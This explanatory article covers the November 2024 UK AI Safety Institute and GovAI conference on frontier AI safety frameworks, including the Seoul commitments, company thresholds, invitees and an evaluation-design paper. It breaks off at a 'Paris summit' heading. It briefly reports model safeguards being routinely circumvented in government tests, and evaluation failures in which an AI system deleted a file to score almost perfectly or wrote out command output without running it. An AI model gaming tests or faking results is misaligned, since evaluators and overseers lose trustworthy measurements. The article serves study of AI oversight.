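# The UK AI Safety Institute's November 2024 conference on frontier AI safety frameworks

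## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks before the conference

On 21 and 22 November 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, held an invitation-only conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. Six months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and the two hosts wanted to speed up the writing and use of those documents. AISI, in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, called the promise laudable but "only the first step", because the science of AI safety was still young. (AISI took the name AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.)

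### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a published document that explains how a company will identify severe risks from its frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems of the day, and keep those risks within limits. What counts as severe is partly a matter of convention. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI, sets the threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, but describes these figures as somewhat arbitrary. It also notes that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, so each developer picks its own.

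A company starts its safety framework with a threat model, an account of how its AI could lead to disaster, such as by helping an amateur build a biological weapon. It then works out a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which it must act, and writes it down before any of its models reaches it. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, show how close the model is to the threshold. Each threshold comes with safeguards that the company must have ready by the time a model reaches it. Someone with authority then decides whether to proceed. If the safeguards are missing, the company withholds the model or stops training it.

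METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that builds tests for dangerous capabilities, introduced this scheme in 2023. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its policy director, Chris Painter (2025), explained why the safeguards tend to come in pairs. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons advice covers the "front door", but anyone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can train it to stop refusing, so the company also needs information security. Painter also argued that the if-then form lets people set aside their disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Those who think dangerous capabilities are far off should have no objection, since if they are right the safeguards won't be triggered. That is mostly true, though the testing takes resources either way, and the scheme depends on evaluations that can detect when a model has the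 dangerous capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum, a body of AI developers, published the industry's version, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, in November 2024. It listed five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. Governance covers how a firm ensures it follows its own framework and how it updates it. The Forum named only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as threats that every framework should cover. It saw no broad consensus on others, such as increasingly autonomous systems.

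### A worked example: Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the second version of its framework into force on 15 October 2024, five weeks before the conference. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), biological weapons share a threshold with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain these weapons and deploy them. Read strictly, this wording requires help with deployment as well as with creating or obtaining the weapons, whereas under the full definition in an appendix, significant help with any one of obtaining, producing or deploying them is enough. The main text is only a summary, so the broader wording presumably counted.

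Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023. It assumed they had money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. It acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Anthropic also treated its list of the specific capabilities of concern as sensitive and planned to share it with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, so outside readers knew what kind of capability counted but not the exact threshold.

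Anthropic would first run a quick check to decide whether a model needed a full assessment. A model needed one if its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, was at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, or if it had six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Testers then had to test versions without safety training, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and had to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. Unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

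Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to meet its ASL-3 Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). For deployment, the company would have to show through simulated attacks that realistic misusers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently. For security, it would have to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, which it expected to occupy roughly 5–10% of its staff. The security requirement did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

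The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide. If the safeguards were ready, and a follow-up assessment showed that stronger ones were not needed, Anthropic could release the model. Otherwise it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If that was not possible, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if security was the problem. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until security was adequate. Anthropic thought that the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary". A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

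Anthropic has since replaced all of this wording. It added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that May. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

### The eight commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The companies that signed agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups eight commitments under three outcomes.

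| Outcome | No. | What signatories undertake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. They identify, assess and manage risks effectively | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, monitor how close a model is, and explain the choice with examples |
| | III | Set out how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
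| | IV | Set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below it |
| | V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and take account of new standards and science |
| 2. They are accountable | VI | Adhere to I–V, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| 3. They are appropriately transparent to outsiders | VII | Report publicly on implementation, except where the harm to safety or to commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit, and share more with trusted actors such as home governments |
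| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

Commitment IV, the strongest, ends with a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds. The UK government's September 2024 press release, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, describes this more bluntly as an agreement to stop developing or deploying any model whose risks the companies could not sufficiently address. That description omits the thresholds, which matter a great deal because each company sets its own, and a company with a very high threshold could keep commitment IV for years without withholding a model. Under commitment II, a company should take advice on its thresholds from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". It may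 define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, the setting in which people use the model or other factors, as long as it is possible to tell when a model has crossed it.

The commitments are also loosely worded elsewhere. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight commitments. Commitment VIII covers only how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could satisfy it by explaining that none are. Alongside the numbered list, the companies affirmed existing good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

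Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

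### The frameworks that already existed

Three of the original signatories had published detailed policies by the time of the conference, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison first published in August 2024 and updated in November. They were Anthropic, which published its first version in September 2023, OpenAI (December 2023) and Google, through Google DeepMind (May 2024). Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had published a policy in July 2024 but had not yet signed the commitments.

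METR found eight elements all three policies shared. Each company named its threat models and attached capability thresholds to them, described how it would secure model weights and limit misuse after release, and stated conditions for halting. Each also intended to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, gave a schedule for the tests, described some form of accountability, and expected to revise its policy. METR's side-by-side excerpts show how much the companies differed within this common outline.

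| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | "High" risk: meaningfully better help for anyone with basic training, or help to an expert with a novel threat | Significant help to a non-expert with known threats; a second threshold for experts and novel threats |
| Growth in effective compute that triggers new tests | 4 times | More than 2 times | 6 times (an aim) |
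| Rule for stopping | No release without ASL-3 safeguards or equivalent interim measures; training of equally capable models pauses until security is adequate | No release above "medium" risk after safeguards; no further development above "high" | Put release or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests |

The three companies had similar concerns about biological weapons. All worried that a model could give amateurs a level of skill that previously required training. They differed more on testing, where Google DeepMind's target allowed a model to grow three times as much between rounds as OpenAI's rule did. Google DeepMind's rule for stopping was also the least strict, because the company could respond to a missing safeguard by improving its tests instead of stopping.

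METR noted that OpenAI had already rated its September 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, "medium" for biological risk because they could help experts plan the operational side of known biological threats. OpenAI's rules still allowed it to release models at that level.

Accountability was the least developed of the eight elements, and METR described what the companies offered on it as "exploratory intentions". OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties. Anthropic planned a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Google DeepMind was still exploring how to involve outsiders. METR compared what the companies had written and did not assess what they did. It was also not a detached observer, since it had originated the idea and advised many companies on their policies.

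### The objection that the commitments were voluntary

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the signing, quotes Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who was leading an international scientific report on AI risks. He welcomed the commitments, especially the promise to halt extremely risky models, but said that "other regulatory measures" would obviously have to accompany them. Recent experience gave him some support. Around the time of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let AISI test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. The Seoul text has no penalty for a signatory that misses the deadline or breaks its own framework.

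Computer Weekly asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson called the commitments "a historic first" and said that, with companies from the US, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China on board, they set a precedent for global standards. The spokesperson did not say when the department would push for mandatory commitments. Still, the idea of a precedent has some merit. Alaga and colleagues thought that lawmakers might later require safety frameworks, in which case regulators would have to judge them, and learning to do that takes time.

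Painter offered a different defence in early 2025, arguing that writing such a policy changes a company from within. He said that executives who regard safety and security work as nice to have come to see that it could one day delay their next model, so they hire more people for it. His account is plausible, but it rests on his experience of advising companies, and he gave no figures. The promise did lead companies to publish policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve by March 2025, all from companies among the 20 that had signed by then.

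It is harder for outsiders to establish whether a company follows its safety framework. When Anthropic issued its October 2024 policy, it disclosed that under the previous version it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company that publishes its lapses evidently takes its policy seriously, but Anthropic itself judged that these posed minimal risk, and its new policy lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

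## How the conference was organised and who was invited

The British government announced the conference on 19 September 2024, less than five months before the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. It planned one and a half days of talks and workshops on how companies could put their Seoul promises into practice. Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, said the discussions would give companies "a clear focus on where and how they can bolster" their safety plans. In the announcement, the government did not mention a new agreement to sign. It said developers would "set out details of their safety frameworks", but the invitation made this optional. Signatories were "welcome" to present a current or draft framework, or part of one.

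AISI led the work and GovAI, whose British office was then in Oxford, co-hosted. The two already worked closely together. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), some of its roughly 30 staff had been seconded to AISI, and the two organisations had published joint research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. GovAI was also giving some of the companies feedback on their frameworks. The hosts therefore knew the practical problems well, but they had also committed a good deal of effort to the idea that safety frameworks could work.

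### "Road to France" and the other San Francisco meeting

AISI billed the conference as a "Road to France" event, part of the run-up to the AI Action Summit in Paris. There were some 100 such events around the world, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page. The summit's five themes were public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance, with none devoted to safety frameworks. But a month before the summit, GovAI researchers Dennis, Clifford and colleagues argued in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that its success depended on three outcomes, one of which was continued progress on key safety commitments.

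The conference is easy to confuse with the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also held in San Francisco that week. On 18 September, a day before the British announcement, the US government had scheduled that meeting for 20 and 21 November. The *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, names the Commerce and State departments as the meeting's hosts. The Network's members were nine countries and the European Union. They also invited developers and academics, but the purpose was cooperation between governments on model testing, risk assessment and the risks from synthetic content, whereas the British event was mainly for companies.

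AISI wrote that its conference "follows" the Network meeting, although both events' dates included 21 November. The conference was a day and a half long, so it could have started that afternoon, but the announcements gave no hours. The timing suited officials who had business at both events, including staff of the American and British institutes. TIME, which reported on the two as separate meetings, noted China's absence from the Network, but the conference was mainly for the signatories, who included the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Whether Zhipu.ai sent anyone is not publicly known.

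### The twelve topics

The hosts modelled the event on an academic conference and asked everyone they invited for submissions on twelve topics. AISI posted the call for submissions online so that outsiders could see the agenda. Nine of the topics were each labelled with the number of at least one Seoul commitment, and together those nine covered all eight commitments.

Four topics dealt with writing and revising the frameworks. Signatories could bring a framework for comment, and anyone could propose improvements to existing ones, including practices from other industries. The hosts asked, under commitment V on keeping up with the science, how frameworks would need to change once AI systems could pose intolerable risks. They also asked what was holding back companies that had not yet produced a framework or a frontier model, and what governments, academics and others could do to help. That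 was probably the most pressing question of the twelve, because most of the signatories had not published a detailed policy.

The next five topics concerned the management of risk, and they follow the order in which a framework operates:

- **Evaluations (commitment I).** What is current best practice, and in what ways might the tests fail to identify a risk?
- **Threat modelling and risk assessment (I).** How should test results feed into a judgement of risk, what else should count, and how large are the various risks today?
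- **Thresholds (II).** How can anyone check that a threshold is adequate, should it depend only on what a model can do, and who should set it?
- **Safeguards during development and deployment (III–IV).** Which techniques are companies using, and how can they tell whether these will hold up?
- **Cybersecurity (III–IV).** How likely is the theft of model weights, which models need what level of protection, and what does it cost?

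The question of who should set thresholds went furthest beyond the Seoul text, which had left that choice to each company. The question about safeguards was timely because earlier that week, TIME reported, the British and American institutes had shared preliminary findings from their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented", as earlier research had found with other systems. Cost was also an issue, since Anthropic expected its next security standard to occupy many staff.

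One topic covered accountability inside companies (commitment VI). The hosts asked what governance and risk management processes companies had, and what they could learn from other industries. For the next topic (commitments VII and VIII), participants were to sort information into what companies should publish, what they should share with select groups and what only governments should see, and to suggest procedures that would ease worries about security and confidentiality. The final topic was third-party scrutiny (VIII), or testing and review by people outside the company. The hosts asked what access to models outsiders currently had, how an industry of independent evaluators and auditors could grow, and what chance outsiders had to influence the frameworks.

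None of the topics covered whether voluntary frameworks were the right tool or when laws should replace them. This is natural for a meeting about carrying out commitments already made, but anyone who shared Yoshua Bengio's view that regulation must accompany those commitments would have had to raise it under another topic.

### Who received invitations

The day after the announcement, someone filed a Freedom of Information request asking who the invitees were, how the hosts had chosen them and how much public money would be spent on them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) of 27 September described two audiences. The primary audience was employees of the signatory companies who were working on the commitments, including technical staff, and the secondary audience was researchers in related areas, such as experts in risk modelling.

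Attendees were to cover their own costs. The department would consider paying for travel, and potentially accommodation, for individual researchers who could not otherwise attend, but it expected few such cases and ruled out anyone working for a private company. It had no final budget for AISI's attendance because it had not yet decided which staff would go, though it meant to keep the number low. It withheld the names of invitees as personal data.

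The requester wrote back the next day to ask how the department was choosing among the "numerous researchers" who fitted the description of the secondary audience. They pointed out that the original request had asked for organisations if the department could not give names, and that it had supplied neither. They also argued that an email address for expressions of interest was unlikely to be the whole procedure.

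The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) of 7 October gave more detail. Researchers qualified through a record of "high quality work relevant to the topics in the call for submissions", or by currently doing such work. For all invitees, the organisers looked for hands-on experience of the research or of writing frameworks. The department also released a list of organisations, but introduced it with a garbled line: "The signatories to the commitments are researchers from". None of the 16 original signatories is on the list. The officials presumably meant that these researchers were invited in addition to the signatories, which would make this a list of the secondary audience.

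It has 44 names, including both hosts. The grouping below is approximate, since several organisations could sit in more than one row.

| Kind | Organisations on the list |
|---|---|
| Evaluators and technical safety or security groups (7) | Apollo Research, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR, Pattern Labs, Redwood Research, Scale AI |
| Universities and their research centres (11) | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Center for Information Technology Policy, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, City University of London, Krueger AI Safety Lab, MIT, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, Northeastern, Stanford, UC Berkeley, York |
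| Other research institutes (5) | Alan Turing Institute, Allen Institute for AI, Center for AI Safety, Epoch AI, Vector Institute |
| Think tanks and policy groups (8) | Carnegie Endowment, Center for Democracy and Technology, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Federation of American Scientists, GovAI, RAND, Tony Blair Institute |
| Regulators and other public bodies (7) | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, EU AI Office, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, UK and US AI Safety Institutes |
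| Groups often critical of large AI companies (3) | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Mozilla |
| Industry and funders (3) | Frontier Model Forum, Hugging Face, Open Philanthropy |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which looks out of place on the list, fits the hosts' questions about what AI companies could learn from other industries. The list is heavily British and American. It has no research organisation from South Korea or China, though three of the original signatories came from those countries. It dates from six weeks before the meeting, so it shows who had been invited by early October, not who attended.

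### Was it right to close the meeting?

The department called the conference "a closed one, primarily held for signatories" and did not defend the choice at length, but there are good reasons for it. Companies are more willing to show an unfinished framework to specialists who can help fix it than to the press, even if some of the specialists work for competitors. Frank discussion of how someone might steal model weights is also better held in private. The department gave a capacity limit of 90, which came to an average of one and a half places each for the 44 organisations on the list and the 16 original signatories. Admitting observers would have left fewer places for people who ran evaluations or wrote frameworks.

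The requester's narrower complaint, about how the organisers picked people, was fair. The department did not say who judged what counted as "high quality work", or by what standard. Researchers whom the hosts already knew had an obvious advantage. Several invited groups were close to the subject or to the hosts. METR had originated the scheme under discussion, and Open Philanthropy was one of GovAI's donors. The emphasis on hands-on experience also kept the guest list technical. No trade union or consumer group appears on it, although the public would bear the risks that the thresholds are supposed to limit.

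But the hosts also invited the AI Now Institute, one of the industry's best-known critics, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which does not champion the industry either. Anyone could also write to the conference's address to ask for a place, although the department promised only to weigh such requests against the same criteria and the space left. Withholding the list of organisations was harder to justify. The department released it nine days after the second request, with no sign of harm to anyone, and could have done so after the first.

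### Attendance, papers and the missing proceedings

The published figures for the size of the conference differ slightly. AISI planned for "approximately 100 attendees", the department put the limit at 90, and GovAI afterwards reported 100 representatives of signatory companies, academia and civil society. The limit may have excluded the hosts' own staff, or the hosts may have found more room. GovAI did not mention government officials, although the October list included seven public bodies, so it is unclear whether the 100 includes them. GovAI also did not say how many of the 100 came from companies, or from which ones.

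By GovAI's count, participants presented 51 accepted papers, about one for every two people there. Many of the presentations were probably very short or ran in parallel, because 51 talks of 15 minutes each would take almost 13 hours, and the conference lasted a day and a half, including workshops. The word "accepted" suggests that the hosts turned some submissions down, but GovAI did not say how many or how it selected papers.

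Before the event, AISI said it intended to publish "a lightly edited set of conference proceedings, including most submissions". This would have partly answered the complaint about access by letting people without an invitation read what the participants wrote. AISI appears never to have published the proceedings. It later updated its conference web page with a note about its February 2025 change of name, but the page still describes the proceedings as a plan and does not link to any. GovAI's annual report gives the number of papers but does not list them or mention proceedings.

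Some of the work appeared separately. In January 2025 Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge published *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, a short paper on what companies should disclose before they train a model, which was one of the questions in the call. Belfield (2025) thanks the conference's participants and organisers for feedback on earlier versions. He calls the event the Conference on Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as GovAI does, while AISI's title uses "frameworks" instead of "commitments". Anyone looking for the rest of the 51 papers has to search under both names and rely on acknowledgements like his.

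## What participants found working and lacking

Neither host appears to have published a summary of what participants said at the conference. AISI's page has the call for submissions but nothing on the discussions. The only public statement about the outcome comes from GovAI, which wrote in its annual report that the conference "resulted in debate, several areas of consensus, and directions for future work". It did not say what participants agreed on, what they debated or what work they proposed.

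Only one of the 51 accepted papers is easy to identify, and it is about evaluations. On the other themes, the best evidence is what the hosts and people close to the conference published around the same time. Those publications show which problems specialists saw, but the participants may not have shared their views.

### The outline of a framework

Participants probably agreed on the basic outline of a safety framework, if they agreed on anything. The Frontier Model Forum's five components match the four parts that Alaga and colleagues named in September 2024, except that the Forum listed thresholds separately. The Forum still called safety frameworks "a relatively nascent concept".

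AISI published its synthesis on 5 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. In *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) summarised what companies, governments and researchers then thought about how to write an effective framework. They grouped emerging practices under three headings, with identification and assessment combined into one. They described frameworks as "novel and rapidly developing" and hoped the paper would be a starting point for further discussion. AISI had co-hosted the conference less than three months before, so they may well have drawn on what people said there. But the paper surveys the field, and readers cannot tell which of its practices, if any, the participants had endorsed.

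Agreeing on a framework's headings leaves much of its content undecided. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already used much the same outline but set quite different rules on when to test and when to stop. GovAI thought that setting thresholds and keeping below them was a considerable challenge that would "likely warrant significant scientific study".

### The accepted paper on evaluations

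Pattern Labs, an evaluation design company now called Irregular, was on the October list of invited organisations. According to Irregular's *FAISC submission accepted* (2024), the conference accepted the company's paper "What Makes an Evaluation Useful?", and its researchers joined a workshop on the most pressing challenges in designing and carrying out frameworks. The company also wrote that the paper was published with the conference's proceedings. No proceedings seem to be online, so the organisers may have circulated them only to participants.

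*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the decision that an evaluation is supposed to inform. A test that misses a dangerous capability can lead a company to release a model it should have held back. A test that is too strict can hold back a harmless model, and people may then distrust the test when a real danger comes along. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators work out who will use the result, and for what, before they write any tasks. This summary is based on the public version from March 2025, which has a slightly different subtitle, so some of the wording may have changed since the conference.

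They illustrate this with a decision-maker who must choose whether to allow the release of an AI system. The worry is that it could enable software developers with no cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure. The design then takes four steps:

1. **The decision.** Experts will study the results and advise on release, so the test does not have to produce an automatic verdict. The decision-maker cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure within their own jurisdiction.
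2. **The threat.** The decision-maker is concerned only with insiders, meaning developers who work for the operators of the infrastructure. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario.
3. **The critical capability.** Insiders can already program and know something about the target, so help with either adds little. The authors focus on "lateral movement", the ability to get from one machine to others inside a network, while still being able to run malicious code.
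4. **The threshold.** Malicious code that ordinary security products would catch is unlikely to do much harm. The authors set the threshold at code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. Testers could try it against the security products that the infrastructure really uses.

This question is much easier to answer than whether a model "can hack", but each step rules something out. The second step excluded outsiders, so a model could stay below this threshold and still be very useful to them. A company would need other evaluations for outsiders. The paper recommends revising the threat models repeatedly as the set of tests grows.

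The 10% figure is a working assumption, given without justification. Whether it is too high depends on what happens when an attack fails. If failures went unnoticed and each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an insider who tried seven times would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure set off an alarm, 10% might be an acceptable risk for some systems.

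### Six properties of a useful evaluation

Gekker and colleagues then list six properties an evaluation should have. They derive these from common failures, most of them from published tests.

| Property | What it requires | A failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The task resembles something an attacker would have to do | Testers cut off internet access, which real attackers have |
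| Absence from training data | The model cannot have memorised the answer | A model wrote out a command together with its correct output, without ever running it |
| Clear difficulty | Testers know how the task relates to the threshold, and that there is no easier way to pass | A system that had to match the contents of a file deleted the file, gave an empty answer and scored almost perfectly |
| Clear subject | Testers state exactly which skill they are measuring | A "cybersecurity" test includes a puzzle about finding a way through a maze |
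| High signal density | The test gives more information than a pass or a fail, for example through checkpoints | A model that gets 90% of the way scores zero |
| Coherent scoring | The score suits the decision that depends on it | A multiple-choice test gives a lucky guess the same mark as real understanding |

Testers need to keep their tests out of a model's training data, which is surprisingly hard. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can discover new flaws in software. They give it a program with a flaw it can exploit to reach a hidden piece of text, and it passes if it submits the text. If the same task was in its training data, the model may just remember the solution. If the flaw became public after training, the model may look it up online, so the test would measure how well it uses known flaws. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic.

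One suggestion is to write new tasks, or to disguise old ones until spotting the connection is harder than solving the task from scratch. Admittedly, testers will struggle to verify this in practice. The cleanest solution is probably to use an unpublished flaw and leave internet access on. But this is expensive, since experts have to find or create each flaw, and a task loses its value once the solution gets out.

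How a model should be scored also depends on the threat. The paper cites hacking tasks by Zhang and colleagues, who scored models in two ways. They recorded whether a model finished the whole task alone, which matters if the worry is an AI that acts autonomously. They also split each task into sub-tasks and averaged the success rate, which is more relevant if the worry is a model that helps a human attacker through the difficult parts. A model that can't finish a task alone could still do well enough on the sub-tasks to be worrying.

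### What a failed test can prove

No single evaluation is enough to decide whether to release a model, so evaluators combine them into suites. The hardest problem is showing that a model *cannot* do something. Gekker and colleagues point out that there are far too many kinds of software flaw to test them all. They ask how testers can know when they have enough similar tasks that a model failing all of them very probably lacks the ability, but they have no general answer.

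They advise varying the type of flaw, the attack setting and the programming language, and making tests overlap so that one lucky or unlucky result does not count for too much. Details that should not matter, such as code style or irrelevant information, can change a model's success rate, and a misleading variable name may confuse a model that is looking for a cryptographic weakness.

This is a serious gap for safety frameworks, which let companies release models largely because of what the models failed to do in tests. GovAI and AISI approached the same problem differently in 2024, by outlining a template for a "cyber inability argument". A developer could use it to argue that a model is safe to release because it is not good enough at hacking to add significantly to the risk, but the argument can't be stronger than the tests behind it.

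Pattern Labs has a commercial interest in demand for careful evaluations, but most of the failures it collected are other people's published results, which readers can check for themselves. Its positive advice has less evidence behind it. The paper does not test whether evaluations with all six properties predict danger better than others, and it describes experimental validation as valuable future work.

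### Thresholds

The hosts had asked whether thresholds should depend only on what a model can do, and Gekker and colleagues mostly favour this. They want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure and to have a justified link to the threat, so that a model which reaches it makes the harm more likely. They also want experts to be able to agree from the test results whether the model has crossed it. A threshold defined as an unacceptable level of risk makes agreement harder, because experts could accept the same results and still disagree about how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. It is better to have that argument while designing the test than when a product is waiting for release.

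This only moves the judgement about risk to an earlier stage, as someone still has to decide which level of capability is dangerous. One way, according to the paper, is to ask whether the model would give attackers more than they already have. But that baseline can rise. Once one capable model is widely available, the next adds little, so a series of small steps could greatly increase what attackers can do without any model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's October 2024 policy avoided this by comparing its models with the online resources of 2023.

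The paper also distinguishes three things a suite can measure: the direct risk from a system, the increase over what other technology already allows, and the risk that remains if the safeguards hold. Each needs different tests. Two companies could run equally good evaluations of similar models and reach opposite conclusions because they measured different things.

Judging by its plans for 2025, GovAI, one of the hosts, did not regard the question of where to set thresholds as settled. It was setting up a threat assessment team to "empirically ground and assess claims about AI risk", including how developers should set thresholds and when the dangers justify particular safeguards. One of its researchers, Jonas Schuett, had also led a survey on thresholds with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. GovAI did not say that either project came out of the conference.

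### Safeguards and the security of model weights

A framework can list safeguards without showing that they are good enough. To address this, both hosts were developing the safety case, a kind of structured argument. A month before the conference, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) noted that aviation and nuclear power already used safety cases.

For example, a company might claim that amateurs cannot get serious help with biological weapons from its model. In a safety case, it would have to break this into smaller claims, such as "the model refuses dangerous requests" and "attempts to get around the refusals rarely work". It would then give evidence for each, perhaps from simulated attacks, and explain why the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as a real misuser. Critics could then challenge a specific step in the argument, instead of having only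 a list of safeguards and the company's assurance that they are adequate.

The GovAI authors did not think safety cases were ready to substantially inform decisions, and they discussed what still had to happen first. AISI returned to the subject after the conference, when companies had released more than 11 frameworks. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that identifying, measuring and reducing the risks was "no easy task", particularly when they were "novel, fast-changing, and hard to pin down". They presented safety cases as a way to put a framework's plans into action. AISI evidently thought many companies still had some way to go in doing this.

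Participants seem to have agreed more about protecting model weights. RAND, a research organisation on the October list, wrote a report on how to secure them. Painter said at a different event that the report had greatly influenced many companies' policies. But a company that knows what security it will need can still fail to have it ready in time, especially if its models improve faster than expected.

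### Governance inside companies

The organisers had asked what AI companies could learn from other industries about managing risk, and one candidate was internal audit. GovAI's researchers had explored the case for setting up internal audit functions at frontier AI developers to give their boards better insight into the activities that create risk. This addresses a weakness of voluntary frameworks, because the executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are usually also under pressure to release it. However, internal auditors are still employees, and they depend on the board being willing to hear bad news.

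There is no sign that the wider question has since been resolved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of each stage of risk management from planning to mitigation, found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus fifteen months after the conference. It also found that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are "often misaligned with, or may undermine," established risk management frameworks. Part of the difficulty is that most risk management standards written for AI predate frontier systems and deal with narrow ones. Companies therefore could not simply adopt an existing standard, but they also risked discarding methods that had worked well in other industries.

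### Transparency and third-party scrutiny

It is unclear whether Belfield's paper on disclosure was one of the 51 accepted papers. He argues that companies should share some information before they train a model. If governments first learn of a powerful new system from a company's blog post, they will always be catching up, and may eventually overreact with poorly targeted restrictions. With earlier notice, they could prepare cybersecurity and police responses to a release. Outside evaluators could also prepare if they knew when training would finish.

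The argument about evaluators is probably the most persuasive, and it fits well with the Pattern Labs paper. New, realistic tasks take time to build, so an evaluator who gets a model shortly before release will have to use existing ones. A company could tell a few testers in confidence when it expects to finish training. Training plans are commercially valuable, and the Seoul commitments let companies withhold such information from the public, but an expected finishing date reveals much less than a training method does.

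By this time at least one large government team could use such notice. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute began building its team in November 2023, and it became one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. Despite its size, the team still depended on companies to give it access to models voluntarily. Neither host has published the participants' answers to the questions on third-party scrutiny.

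## What companies and governments did next

In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues at GovAI called the conference "an additional checkpoint" on the Seoul promise and wrote that companies had shared detailed updates on their safety frameworks there. They did not name the companies or describe the updates. They hoped that signatories would report again at the Paris summit, and that big Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would sign.

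### The Paris summit

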